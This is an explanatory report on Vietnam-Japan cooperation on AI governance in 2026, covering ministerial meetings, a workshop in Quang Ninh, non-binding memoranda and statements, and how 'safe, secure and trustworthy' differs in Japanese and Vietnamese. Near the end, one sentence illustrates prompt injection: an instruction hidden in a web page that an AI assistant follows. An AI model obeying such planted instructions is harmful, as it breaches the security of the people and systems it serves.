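# Vietnam and Japan's cooperation on safe and trusted AI

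## What happened in October 2026

Vietnam's science ministry and Japan's communications ministry are working together on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), with the declared aim of making the technology "safe, secure and trustworthy". The two ministers, Vu Hai Quan of Vietnam and Fujii Hisayuki of Japan, met in Tokyo on 2 October 2026. On 30 October, officials, researchers and companies from both countries held a workshop in Quang Ninh, on the coast of northern Vietnam, about putting international AI principles into practice. The workshop consisted of speeches and discussion, and the press reports mention no new signed document.

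### Terms and institutions

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company procedures that guide how organisations build and use AI, and that determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. Much of it now deals with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also enables them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. People can use the same model to draft a contract in Hanoi and to answer a patient in Osaka, which is one reason governments compare their rules.

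The principles that Vietnam and Japan discussed come from the G7, a group of seven industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. The G7 can agree on common positions but cannot pass laws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a larger, Paris-based body of mostly wealthy countries that collects data, compares policies and writes recommendations. Japan belongs to both and Vietnam to neither, so Vietnam had no seat in the group where the principles originated.

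Vietnam belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN's digital ministers met on 15 and 16 January 2026 and, in the *Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), reaffirmed the aims of ASEAN's founding text, the Bangkok Declaration of 8 August 1967, particularly economic growth. Japan is not a member of ASEAN but meets its digital ministers regularly. The Japanese and Vietnamese ministers co-chaired the fifth of those meetings in Vietnam the same week, according to *Results of Visit to the Socialist Republic of Viet Nam* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

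Japan's communications ministry, which oversees telecommunications and local government, runs the Japanese side of the cooperation. Its counterpart is Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, which absorbed the former Ministry of Information and Communications on 1 March 2025 and is now responsible for AI policy. The two ministries already had a memorandum of cooperation, which their ministers signed on 2 May 2026.

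### The ministers' meeting in Tokyo

Vu Hai Quan had several appointments in Tokyo on 2 October 2026, including a talk with Fujii. *Le Vietnam et le Japon élargissent leur coopération technologique* (Lecourrier.vn, 2026), a Vietnamese news agency story in French, is the fullest report of the day. It covers the two ministers' conversation in two sentences. They discussed AI, digital infrastructure, the training of skilled people, and the coordination of policy on information and communications. The story attributes no decision to them.

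The minister also met Seki Yoshihiro, who heads Japan's education and science ministry. A different Japanese ministry works with Vietnam on AI governance. Vietnam asked Japan to keep granting scholarships for master's and doctoral study in strategic technologies. It also proposed setting up a small laboratory for making experimental chips at the Vietnam-Japan University and extending Nexus, a joint programme on semiconductors and advanced training, to AI, quantum technology and health. The two ministers agreed to have the responsible bodies in each country continue the discussions, the only agreed step that Lecourrier.vn reports from that day.

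On the same day Vu Hai Quan spoke at the Vietnam-Japan Digital Technology Forum, where more than 250 leaders of companies and technology organisations discussed how Vietnamese firms might move from doing outsourced work for Japanese clients to research and product development. He proposed four lines of cooperation:

- modernising companies' core technology systems to raise productivity;
- joint research, design and testing in fields such as AI, robotics and drones;
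- training AI engineers to fit what companies need;
- bringing jointly developed products into world markets and supply chains.

That list is an industrial programme and does not include safety. The workshop's title does not show how much of the relationship is about engineers, chips and sales. The minister finished the day with visits to the University of Tokyo and to FPT Japan, the local arm of the Vietnamese technology company FPT, which also appeared at the October workshop.

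Lecourrier.vn and the state broadcaster VOV, in *Việt Nam và Nhật Bản thúc đẩy hợp tác giáo dục* (2026), both named the minister as Fujii in their reports that day. A different minister, Hayashi Yoshimasa, signed the May 2026 memorandum, according to the *Signing of Memorandum of Cooperation* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Nguyen Manh Hung, then Vietnam's science minister, made a very similar visit to the same Japanese ministry exactly a year earlier, on 2 October 2025. He met Adachi Masashi, a state minister, which in Japan ranks below the minister. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam, Japan boost ties in science-technology, semiconductors* gives only the day and month of the visit. The year follows from the account in the Vietnamese army newspaper QDND, in which Adachi recalls Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru's April trip to Vietnam, which took place in 2025.

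### Vietnam International Digital Week

The October workshop was part of Vietnam International Digital Week, a conference that brings governments, international organisations and technology companies to Vietnam for policy talks, bilateral forums and a trade exhibition. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam International Digital Week opens in Quang Ninh* (2023) reports that the second edition opened on 12 December 2023, also in Quang Ninh, with delegates from ASEAN countries and their partners. *Themes to be discussed at the Vietnam International Digital Week 2025* (2025), published in the science ministry's journal VJST, describes the 2025 edition as the fourth.

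AI governance was already the theme in 2025, when the week opened in Ninh Binh on 27 October. VJST's *Vietnam International Digital Week 2025* (2025) reported participants from more than 30 countries and an expected attendance of about 800. At a ministerial round table on AI governance, Nguyen Manh Hung, then science minister, committed Vietnam to AI that would be "open", "sovereign", safe and human-centred, and argued that open-source AI helps small countries master advanced technology. A year later, a new minister also expressed the wish to be both open and independent.

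Vietnam International Digital Week 2026 ran from 28 to 30 October. Vietnam's science ministry organised it with Quang Ninh's People's Committee, the local executive, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Quảng Ninh đăng cai Tuần lễ Số Quốc tế Việt Nam 2026* (2026). Báo Ảnh Việt Nam's *越南国际数字周在广宁市开幕* (2026) reported that about 500 delegates came from nearly 30 countries. The theme in English was "Smart Connectivity: AI Governance, Shaping AI Transformation", according to Vietnam News' *Vietnam International Digital Week 2026 to take place in Quảng Ninh* (2026).

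Opening Vietnam International Digital Week, Vu Hai Quan called AI a strategic technology and a driver of growth and national competitiveness. He said autonomy means having enough capacity to cooperate with others as an equal, not turning inward. Lecourrier.vn's *Quang Ninh accueille la Semaine internationale du numérique du Vietnam 2026* (2026) reports that he also offered foreign governments, universities and companies cooperation on research, training, technical standards, data sharing and cross-border data flows.

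VnExpress' preview of the programme, *Những vấn đề nổi bật sẽ thảo luận tại Tuần lễ số* (2026), lists the planned subjects of the governance talks, including sandboxes (arrangements that let a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision), standards, testing, incident reporting, and the compatibility of different countries' governance frameworks. The organisers expected Vietnam, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Laos and Cambodia at the ministers' round table on the first morning.

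Japan was one of several partners in the programme, which also included forums with Australia and the European Union and, according to Lecourrier.vn, a workshop with China on AI research and applications. Judging by the descriptions of these events, the workshop with Japan differed from the others in its focus on safety and risk, under an international scheme that Japan had helped to start.

### The workshop in Quang Ninh

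The October workshop probably took place on the 30th. VnExpress and Lecourrier.vn both give the 29th, but they published before the workshop, and organisers often move sessions. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam, Japan step up cooperation on safe, trusted AI* (2026), published afterwards, has photo captions that place the speakers at the workshop on the 30th.

The event's formal purpose was to carry out cooperation under the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose member governments support the voluntary principles for advanced AI that the G7 began drawing up in 2023. The theme was "From principles to action" and Vietnam-Japan cooperation in developing and applying safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the Vietnamese government's news site (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Việt Nam*, 2026). Government agencies, research institutes and businesses from both countries took part.

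Nguyen Thi Ngoc Trang gave the opening remarks. She is acting head of the science ministry's National Institute for Digital Technologies and Digital Transformation. She said Vietnam sees AI as one of the forces that will renew how the state governs and change how the economy grows. She concluded that the country therefore has to build up its own technological capacity while widening its international cooperation and learning from advanced experience in governance. Her minister had made the same argument at the opening of the week.

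Koizumi Hidechika, director for international affairs in the Global Strategy Bureau of Japan's communications ministry, spoke in person for Japan. He stressed that bilateral talks are useful for putting principles of safe AI governance into practice. He also praised Vietnam's active role in the Friends Group, and took the presence of agencies and companies from both countries as a sign of a shared interest in safe and trustworthy AI. His remarks were diplomatic and committed nobody to anything, but they show that the ministry thinks the principles already exist and that meetings like this are for working out how to apply them.

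His colleague Teramura Yukio, assistant vice-minister for international affairs, joined online. He outlined Japan's approach to AI governance, safety and risk management, and its efforts to strengthen cooperation with ASEAN. Earlier that month, Japan's government had held an online session on one such effort, an initiative for creative cooperation on AI between ASEAN and Japan, during an ASEAN summit on AI, as VOV's *Nhật Bản chủ động thúc đẩy hợp tác AI với ASEAN* (2026) reported on 7 October. Japan's work with Vietnam thus fits into a wider policy of AI cooperation with the region.

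Dang Chien Cong, from the same institute as Trang, spoke about strategic autonomy, a country's ability to make its own choices without depending on one foreign power or supplier. He discussed how Vietnam could have it within an open and interconnected AI ecosystem, and linked it to the country's National AI Strategy, which sets goals to 2030 and a vision to 2045. Three days earlier, VnExpress had listed strategic autonomy among the safety workshop's planned topics, along with the assessment of safety and reliability.

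The remaining sessions dealt with applying governance frameworks. Tuoi Tre News names the organisations behind three of the presentations, and all those organisations are Vietnamese.

| Presenter | Who they are | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| FPT | A large Vietnamese technology company with a branch in Japan | The step from AI governance frameworks to "enterprise AI operating systems" |
| VNPT AI | The AI arm of the state-owned telecoms group VNPT | Its experience in building and deploying trusted AI infrastructure, platforms and products |
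| Ministry of Justice | The Vietnamese ministry in charge of the legal system | Plans for national big data infrastructure and for an autonomous, trustworthy ecosystem of legal AI |

"Enterprise AI operating system" has no settled meaning, but companies usually use it for a layer of software through which a business runs and supervises its AI tools. FPT therefore presumably discussed how to build the rules into the software that staff use every day. The Ministry of Justice attended as a future owner of AI systems, in a field where a wrong answer can cause someone to lose a right or a court case. Under its plan, the technology should be both trustworthy and under Vietnamese control. Other discussions covered risk management in companies, the assessment of AI safety and reliability, responsible innovation, and the use of AI in business.

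### What kind of event this was

The October workshop was a meeting for exchanging views. Both reports of it open with the discussion of how to apply the principles, whereas a signing would normally have come first if there had been one. The reported speeches contain no deadline, budget or joint project, although the workshop was billed as a move from principles to action. The speakers' rank also fits this reading. The most senior person named in the reports was an assistant vice-minister on a video link, whereas two ministers signed the May 2026 memorandum, and Japan's communications ministry published a notice of it within five days.

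The evidence calls for some caution because it is all Vietnamese and comes largely from one source. Tuoi Tre News credits its account to the Vietnamese government's news service, and its summaries of the speeches closely follow those in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, so the two articles are closer to one source than to two independent ones. The reports of the ministers' meeting in Tokyo are also Vietnamese. A Japanese account of either event could add detail, most likely about Teramura's presentation, for which the available reports give only a list of subjects.

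The Vietnamese government's site links the two October events with the claim that the ministers' talk on 2 October laid a basis for cooperation on digital infrastructure, technology development and safe AI governance. The topics reported from Tokyo are compatible with this, although they don't include AI safety as such. Higher-level talks followed on 9 November, when Vietnam's leader, To Lam, met Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae in Japan, and the two sides agreed to promote cooperation on AI, space technology, semiconductors and medical technology. The headline of Dân trí's *Nhật Bản tích cực đóng góp vào kế hoạch đào tạo* (2026) was about Japan's contribution to a Vietnamese plan to train 100 people to doctoral level in AI.

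## What the two governments have committed themselves to

Vietnam and Japan's commitments on AI consist of a memorandum between two ministries, a statement that Japan's communications minister adopted with ASEAN's digital ministers, and promises that the two countries' leaders made in May and November 2026. None of these is a treaty, and how much each one matters depends partly on what kind of document it is.

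### Treaties, memoranda and statements

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges states to carry out the treaties they have joined in good faith. If one state fails to, the other can hold it responsible for a breach. A text's title does not settle whether it is a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice found that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain bound both countries, because of what the ministers had agreed to in them.

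A memorandum of cooperation normally creates no rights or duties for the state under international law. It lists the subjects on which two ministries or agencies intend to work together. Vietnam has a separate law for such agreements by ministries, provinces and other bodies, the 2020 Law on International Agreements. A ministry can sign a memorandum quickly, but it can promise only what its own powers and budget allow.

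Ministers use a joint statement to record a shared position and what they intend to do about it. Leaders use a vision statement to do the same for the whole relationship between two countries, and ministries learn from it what their leaders want. A workshop creates no commitment unless the participants sign something there.

| Instrument | Example | Binding in law? | Who carries it out | If nobody does |
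|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The 2021 agreement on transferring defence equipment | Yes | The two governments | The other state can claim a breach |
| Memorandum of cooperation | The May 2026 memorandum | Normally not | The two ministries | It stays on paper or lapses |
| Ministers' joint statement | The ASEAN-Japan statement of January 2026 | No | Ministries and ASEAN bodies | Ministers can raise it at the next annual meeting |
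| Leaders' vision statement | The statement of 9 November 2026 | No | Whichever ministries the leaders instruct | Leaders can raise it at the next summit |
| Workshop | The October workshop | No | The participants, if they wish | Nothing |

The vision statement of November 2026, which Báo Ảnh Việt Nam printed in Japanese, bases the two countries' defence cooperation on a joint vision from 2018, a memorandum from 2011 and an equipment agreement from 2021. On the day of the statement, the two governments also decided to open preliminary talks on a binding agreement about consular affairs, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *日越首脳が「共同ビジョン声明」 半導体の共同研究6件、原子力・日越大学で文書交換* (2026). The agreement would oblige each country to notify the other's consulate every time it detains one of the other's citizens. The governments announced no comparable talks on AI.

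### From telecoms to AI

The two ministries were working together before the current interest in AI. Japan's communications ministry first signed a memorandum with Vietnam's former Ministry of Information and Communications in 2010, and the ministers renewed it on 6 August 2024, together with a separate one on postal services, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications of Japan's *Signing of Memorandum of Cooperation in the fields of Information and communications* (2024). The renewed memorandum probably covered Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with equipment from several makers. The Japanese ministry lists a memorandum with Vietnam from August 2024 under its Open RAN work, after a feasibility study in the 2022 financial year.

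Nguyen Manh Hung described Vietnam's new AI strategy during his visit to the Japanese ministry on 2 October 2025 and said he hoped Japan's government and companies would take part in it. He also mentioned that more than 60 Vietnamese IT firms were working in the Japanese market. VietnamPlus reports no agreement on AI from that conversation.

His other appointment that day, at the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which funds research, covered more concrete plans, but they were for chips. Vietnam was to send 60 young doctoral researchers to Japan to join semiconductor projects, as a step towards a goal of 500 highly skilled specialists. The two sides also planned to share the cost of projects lasting five to ten years. Since then, the research agencies have continued to set numbers of people and projects, while the communications ministry has continued to name subjects for discussion.

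### The ASEAN-Japan statement and work plan of January 2026

At the meeting of ASEAN and Japanese digital ministers in Hanoi on 15 January 2026, Japan presented a joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and a work plan for the year. The ministers adopted the statement and welcomed the plan, according to *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The statement was the first joint statement between ASEAN and Japan on any digital subject, according to the ministry's annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026).

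The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) introduces its 16 points with "we hereby commit to", which is strong language for a text of this kind, but the verbs that follow are weaker. Six points begin with "cooperate", and others with "explore", "encourage" or "highlight". Under point 15, the ministers commit to recognising the critical role of cybersecurity, which requires no action beyond adopting the statement.

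The points that bear most directly on governance and safety are these:

- to strengthen the safety of AI systems on the basis of ASEAN's own guides, a United Nations resolution and the Hiroshima AI Process's Code of Conduct, a list of voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI;
- to cooperate on legal frameworks among ASEAN countries, and to work out how the Code of Conduct and Japan's guidelines for business correspond to the ASEAN guides;
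- to explore how ASEAN countries might engage with the Friends Group;
- to deepen work with ASEAN's working group on AI governance on testing, safety benchmarks and methods of evaluation.

On the third point, Vietnam was already one of nine ASEAN countries in the Friends Group by the end of December 2025, two weeks before the ministers promised to explore joining. On law, Japan offers to cooperate with ASEAN countries in developing their AI-related laws, but no country has to pass or change one. *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development*, a Jiji Press report, described this more broadly as an agreement to work together on preparing AI-related laws.

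The ministers set no funding, deadlines or penalties for any of the 16 points. They named channels for the work, including the working group and the ASEAN AI Safety Network, but assigned no office to report whether each point had been carried out.

The *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications of Japan, 2026) lists tasks on AI, including holding an in-person meeting of the Friends Group in March 2026, helping with language models in national languages, supporting ASEAN's work on safety benchmarks, and matching the Code of Conduct with the ASEAN guide.

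Some of these commitments were a year old. In its plan for 2025, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications already intended to match the Code of Conduct with the ASEAN guide and to cooperate on criteria for evaluating AI safety. The English version of that plan also included an in-person meeting of the Friends Group in February 2025. The matching exercise may be worth repeating because the January statement also covers ASEAN's additional guide on generative AI, which gives officials more to compare. But because the task was carried over from the previous year's plan, it is poor evidence that cooperation is accelerating.

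The plan also shows how much money the communications ministry has for this kind of work. Since 2009 the ministry has contributed 2.1 million US dollars, or roughly 125,000 dollars a year, to the ASEAN-Japan ICT Fund, which pays for digital projects across the region. A larger project may follow, as Japan wants to extend the training offered by the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre to AI security, AI development and AI governance. The project is provisionally scheduled for June 2027 to May 2031, and in January 2026 the ministry had not settled the cost. Officials, operators of critical infrastructure and smaller companies could attend, so this is the item most likely to train Vietnamese staff in AI governance.

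### The memorandum of May 2026

Hayashi Yoshimasa and Vu Hai Quan signed the new memorandum with the January statement in mind, according to *Signing of Memorandum of Cooperation in the Fields of Information and Communications* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Their deputies, Imagawa Takuo and Bui Hoang Phuong, exchanged the originals in front of the two prime ministers on 2 May 2026. The ministries commit to strengthening their cooperation with each other and to promoting exchanges among companies, universities and research institutes.

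The subjects in the Japanese summary are AI, "such as large language models and AI governance", Open RAN, digital infrastructure, emerging technologies such as the Internet of Things (everyday devices and machines connected to a network), and improving the environment for using the internet. The Ministry of Science and Technology of Viet Nam gives a different list in *Viet Nam and Japan sign cooperation document to promote ICT* (2026), which leaves out both AI governance and Open RAN. Its list covers generative AI and large language models, 5G and 6G mobile networks, cloud computing, internet safety and security, digital economy policy, data governance, the Internet of Things, joint research, and coordination in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms.

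Both summaries could be accurate. "Digital infrastructure" can include 5G and cloud computing, and the Japanese phrase about the internet environment may well be what the Vietnamese ministry calls internet safety. But the ministries chose different subjects to highlight to their own publics. Japan's ministry, which promotes the Hiroshima AI Process abroad, highlighted AI governance, while Vietnam's highlighted technologies, training and growth. Neither listed AI safety as a separate subject.

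The two announcements do not reproduce the memorandum, so it is unclear how long the agreement runs, whether the ministries must meet, and whether it contains the common clause stating that it creates no legal obligations. They also mention no budget, project or timetable. There was some follow-up at a working session in June 2026, where Vu Hai Quan called security and safety Vietnam's top priorities in AI, Open RAN and 5G, and welcomed early cooperation between the Vietnamese telecoms operators MobiFone and VNPT and Japanese companies, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology of Viet Nam.

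Memoranda like this one are also common. Vietnam's science ministry signed one with China on information technology and digital transformation in Beijing on 15 April 2026 (VJST, *Vietnam and China expand Cooperation in Digital Technology*, 2026). On 6 May, four days after the exchange with Japan, Vu Hai Quan exchanged another with India that also covers AI (Ministry of Science and Technology of Viet Nam, *Vietnam and India Promote Strategic Cooperation in Digital Technology and Rare Earths*, 2026). Japan's ministry announced a joint declaration of intent on AI with the Philippines on 28 May (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications of Japan, *Press Release 2026 May*, 2026). Both ministries commonly make such agreements, so the memorandum is not by itself a sign of special closeness. Its reference to AI governance and the January statement behind it distinguish it from a general technology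 agreement.

### The prime ministers' meeting of 2 May 2026

At their meeting that morning, Takaichi Sanae and Vietnam's prime minister, Le Minh Hung, welcomed the memorandum and agreed to cooperate on AI models that reflect Vietnam's language and culture, and on models for particular industries, according to *Japan-Viet Nam Summit Meeting*, a summary from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. The summary lists AI under economic security, with energy, critical minerals, semiconductors and space, and does not mention AI safety.

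The prime ministers also issued a list of priority items, which Japan's foreign ministry published, with four entries on AI. Under the two general entries, the countries will cooperate through an existing ASEAN-Japan initiative on AI, and Japan will support training through development aid and links between universities and companies. In the third, Japan offers computing power and know-how for jointly developing language models and industry models, but specifies no quantity or date. In the fourth, the governments decided to support a joint project between Hiroshima University and Hanoi University of Science and Technology on an AI-driven transport platform.

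The communications ministry's memorandum appears in the list under science and technology, not AI. There, the leaders confirm that they will cooperate under it in telecoms and similar fields. An official who read only this list would conclude that AI governance was a small part of the relationship.

The same list gives figures for semiconductors that can be checked later. The two countries would jointly support five research projects from a first call for proposals, and they expected to support up to ten from a second. The projects belong to the NEXUS programme, which JST leads across ASEAN with a budget of about 100 million US dollars for 2024 to 2029, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology of Viet Nam. In November, JST announced that the two countries had chosen six projects from a further call, after experts considered 16 applications. Each project is planned to run for 42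 months. The total of six is below the upper figure of ten that the leaders had given.

### The Joint Vision Statement of 9 November 2026

To Lam and Takaichi adopted the Joint Vision Statement at their meeting in Tokyo. Its stated purpose, as translated in Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam, Japan issue Joint Vision Statement* (2026), is to raise the countries' "Comprehensive Strategic Partnership" to new heights. The leaders set out four areas of cooperation: science, technology and innovation; education and training; production and supply chains; and finance, investment and aid.

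The economic part of the statement mentions AI twice. In paragraph 10, the leaders say they wish to promote a new generation of development aid in fields such as AI, semiconductors and energy security. In paragraph 16, on managing the sea, they agree to promote information sharing, better awareness of what is happening at sea, and cooperation in applying AI and other advanced technologies. Neither paragraph deals with AI safety or mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, and neither gives a sum, a date or the name of a body responsible for AI.

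One of the 11 documents that the governments exchanged on the same occasion matters more for AI. In it, Vietnam's science ministry and Japan's education and science ministry arrange to cooperate on AI research and development. Takaichi said that joint AI research through NEXUS would be part of Japan's help with Vietnam's plan for AI doctorates. JST has announced plans to include AI in its next joint call. 日本時事新聞 reported that the programme can pay the Japanese host institution up to 3.9 million yen a year for the living costs and research of each young Vietnamese researcher who wants to take a doctorate in Japan.

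### Whether the cooperation has stepped up

Tuoi Tre News wrote in its headline on the October workshop that the two countries "step up" their cooperation on safe AI, but its summary more cautiously described them as "seeking to strengthen" it. The headline's claim can be tested by looking for a new duty for a ministry, money set aside for AI, shared staff or a shared standing body, and results that outsiders can read. The starting point is the 2024 memorandum.

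| Step | New duty | Money for AI | Shared staff or body | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, 2 October 2025 | None reported | None reported | Doctoral researchers, for chips only | None reported |
| ASEAN-Japan statement, January 2026 | General promises to cooperate | None | Existing ASEAN bodies | None |
| ASEAN-Japan work plan, January 2026 | Tasks for one year, some from 2025 | Small general fund; AI training not yet costed | Training centre, planned to cover AI from 2027 | Comparison of rules still a task |
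| May 2026 memorandum | Cooperation on listed subjects | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Prime ministers' list, 2 May 2026 | An offer of computing power | Aid for training, no amount | One joint university project | None yet |
| Joint Vision Statement, AI passages | None | Aid, no amount | None | None |
| AI research arrangement and NEXUS, November 2026 | An AI call, planned | Up to 3.9 million yen a year per doctoral researcher | Vietnamese researchers in Japanese institutions | None yet |

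On this evidence, cooperation has increased in AI research and training, where there are now projects, places and money. It has also reached a higher political level, since the countries' leaders discussed AI twice in about six months. In AI safety and governance, the increase is in meetings and documents that mention the subject. The Joint Committee on Science and Technology, the only standing bilateral body in the wider field, had still not restarted. In April 2025 the prime ministers agreed to aim to restart it in 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam, Japan issue joint communiqué*, and in May 2026 their successors confirmed that they were arranging a meeting for that year.

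### The case for and against non-binding documents

The best argument for working this way is speed. The ministries completed their memorandum less than four months after the January statement. A treaty would have needed legal review in both countries and possibly approval by both parliaments, and a detailed treaty on how to test AI models could be out of date before it came into force. Officials can rewrite an annual work plan every January, and they can drop an evaluation method that proves useless without a formal amendment.

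Loose wording also lets more countries take part. ASEAN's members have very different legal systems and technical capacities, but they could adopt one text with Japan because it did not require them to change their laws. Memoranda also suit Vietnam because it can sign them with Japan, China and India within a month, whereas a binding agreement on AI rules with one of them might restrict what it could agree with the others.

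One argument against this approach is that nobody has to explain a delay. The comparison of the Code of Conduct and the ASEAN guide had no deadline, so officials could carry it over from 2025 to 2026. Each side can also easily read its own preferences into an agreement, as the two summaries of the May 2026 memorandum suggest. The documents also depend on the people in office, because a new minister can stop acting on a memorandum without any formal step. Both ministries changed ministers between January and October 2026, but Fujii and Vu Hai Quan took up the subject again in Tokyo in October.

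Much of this criticism, though, is about vagueness, and a non-binding text can still be precise, as the chip projects show. The leaders gave an expected number of projects in a non-binding list, JST and the Vietnamese ministry held the competition, and the public can compare six projects with ten. The two ministries could do the same for AI governance in their next work plan by setting a date for publishing the comparison of the rules and naming an office on each side to finish it.

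## What "safe, secure and trustworthy" means to each side

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" is in the title of the January 2026 statement, but the ministers who adopted the statement did not define the phrase. Neither ministry defined it when announcing the May 2026 memorandum. The definitions have to come from other texts, which differ.

### Three properties

An AI system is safe if it does not harm people, either in normal use or when something goes wrong. It is secure if intruders and dishonest insiders cannot steal from it, shut it down or change how it behaves. It is trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it. For that, it must be safe and secure, it must treat people fairly, and someone must answer for its mistakes.

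A program that calculates drug doses might run on a closely guarded hospital network and still get the dose wrong for small children, which makes it secure but unsafe. A medical chatbot might give sound advice but be insecure because hackers could alter its settings to change that advice. Few people would call a bank's credit-scoring system trustworthy if it turned down applicants from one ethnic group without giving a reason, even if it worked as its engineers intended and resisted every attack.

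Japan's guidelines for business also distinguish safety from security. *人間とAIの健全な協働に向けて* (2026), a chapter of a white paper by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, summarises the guidelines. For safety, companies should analyse risks, prevent harm from uses outside a system's purpose, and check that its output is accurate enough for the job. For security, they should protect confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (the system works when people need it).

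The ministry cites the OECD's much wider definition of "trustworthy", under which a system respects human rights and privacy, is fair, transparent, explainable, robust, safe and secure, and has developers and users who are accountable for it. This makes the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" partly redundant. Most of the political disagreement is about "trustworthy", while engineers can settle much of an argument about "safe" or "secure" by testing.

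### From Hiroshima to Hanoi

The G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* on 30 October 2023, the same day President Joe Biden signed an executive order with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. The G7 document names safe, secure and trustworthy AI as its aim without defining it, but its guidance to developers gives some idea of what the governments meant. Developers should test systems so that they "do not pose unreasonable risks", and should guard their servers, data and model weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) against intruders and insiders.

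The G7 asks for less under the heading of trust. Its *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which also apply to organisations that only use AI, add a twelfth principle on "trustworthy and responsible use". Organisations following this principle should improve their own and others' digital literacy and share information about new risks.

The United States then took the phrase to the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the American draft without a vote on 21 March 2024, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines the three words only as a group. They refer to civilian AI that is, among other things, reliable, explainable, inclusive and protective of privacy, and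 that fully respects human rights and international law from design to decommissioning. The definition mentions neither democracy nor protection against intruders, although the Assembly later includes such protection among the measures it encourages.

That made the text easier for very different governments to support. Japan was among the first sponsors, and Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology reported in *Viet Nam co-sponsors UN's first AI resolution* (2024) that Vietnam had joined them. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported 123 co-sponsors, including China.

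The January 2026 statement builds on the UN resolution and the Code of Conduct, but ASEAN and Japan chose milder wording. They commit to human oversight, privacy, protection from discrimination and "human-centred values", but do not mention human rights, the rule of law or democracy.

| Text | Who supports it | Which AI it concerns | Values attached to the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima principles, 2023 | The G7 | The most advanced systems | Human rights, rule of law, due process, democracy |
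| UN resolution, 2024 | The General Assembly; Vietnam and Japan co-sponsored it | Civilian systems | Human rights, international law |
| ASEAN-Japan statement, 2026 | ASEAN and Japan | AI in general | "Human-centred values", privacy, non-discrimination |
| May 2026 memorandum | The two ministries | Language models and AI governance, in Japan's summary | None in the published summaries |

The texts stop mentioning democracy once countries outside the G7 help write them, which could be seen as dilution. ASEAN and Japan arguably brought human rights back in by citing earlier texts, since the ministers name the UN resolution as a basis for their work on AI safety. But a reference in a non-binding statement only helps if somebody later uses it, and neither the published accounts of the May 2026 memorandum nor the press reports of the October workshop mention human rights.

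### The phrase in Japanese and Vietnamese

The middle word changes most in translation.

| English | Japanese slogan | Vietnamese workshop theme | Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | *anzen*: safety | *an toàn*: safety | *an toàn*: safety |
| Secure | *anshin*: peace of mind | *bảo mật*: keeping information confidential | *an ninh*: security |
| Trustworthy | *shinrai dekiru*: that one can trust | *đáng tin cậy*: worthy of trust | *độ tin cậy*: reliability |

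*Anshin* describes a person's state of mind rather than a property of a machine. Japanese officials often pair it with *anzen* when they talk about food, disasters or neighbourhoods, so the slogan sounds natural in Japanese. But people can feel at ease with a system that is easy to break into. The communications ministry addresses this problem in its white paper, arguing that people need to be able to trust AI appropriately, without overconfidence or blanket distrust.

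The Japanese version of the G7's principles for AI developers, *高度なAIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際指針*, still covers protection from hackers. It uses *anshin* in the statement of aims, but the English loanword *sekyuriti* for testing and for protecting model weights. The boundary between security and safety is also loose. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives cybersecurity as its example of cooperation on safety in *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025), an outline of its AI initiative with ASEAN.

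*Bảo mật*, the word in the workshop's theme, is narrower than the English "secure". It corresponds to confidentiality, the first of the three parts of security in Japan's business guidelines. For example, if an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and an AI assistant follows it, the attacker can breach the system's security without seeing any secret information.

Vietnamese lawmakers use more terms. Article 4 of the AI law, the National Assembly's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), lists system safety, data security and the confidentiality of information as separate aims. *An ninh*, their broader word for security, also appears in the Vietnamese term for "national security".

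The difference could matter when officials turn the slogan into tasks. A Japanese official asked to improve *anshin* might commission a public opinion survey or clearer explanations for users. A Vietnamese colleague asked to improve *bảo mật* would be more likely to order an audit of who can read the data. Both could report progress on the same work plan item after doing different work, and a short glossary would prevent that.

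The two countries' concerns overlap. Japan's guidelines contain detailed security measures, and Vietnam's law encourages groups that build public trust in AI. The Japanese text of the developers' principles is marked as a provisional translation, so it does not replace the English. Two Vietnamese outlets left "secure" out of their headlines about the October workshop. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ used "safe, trustworthy AI", and Tuoi Tre News used "safe, trusted AI".

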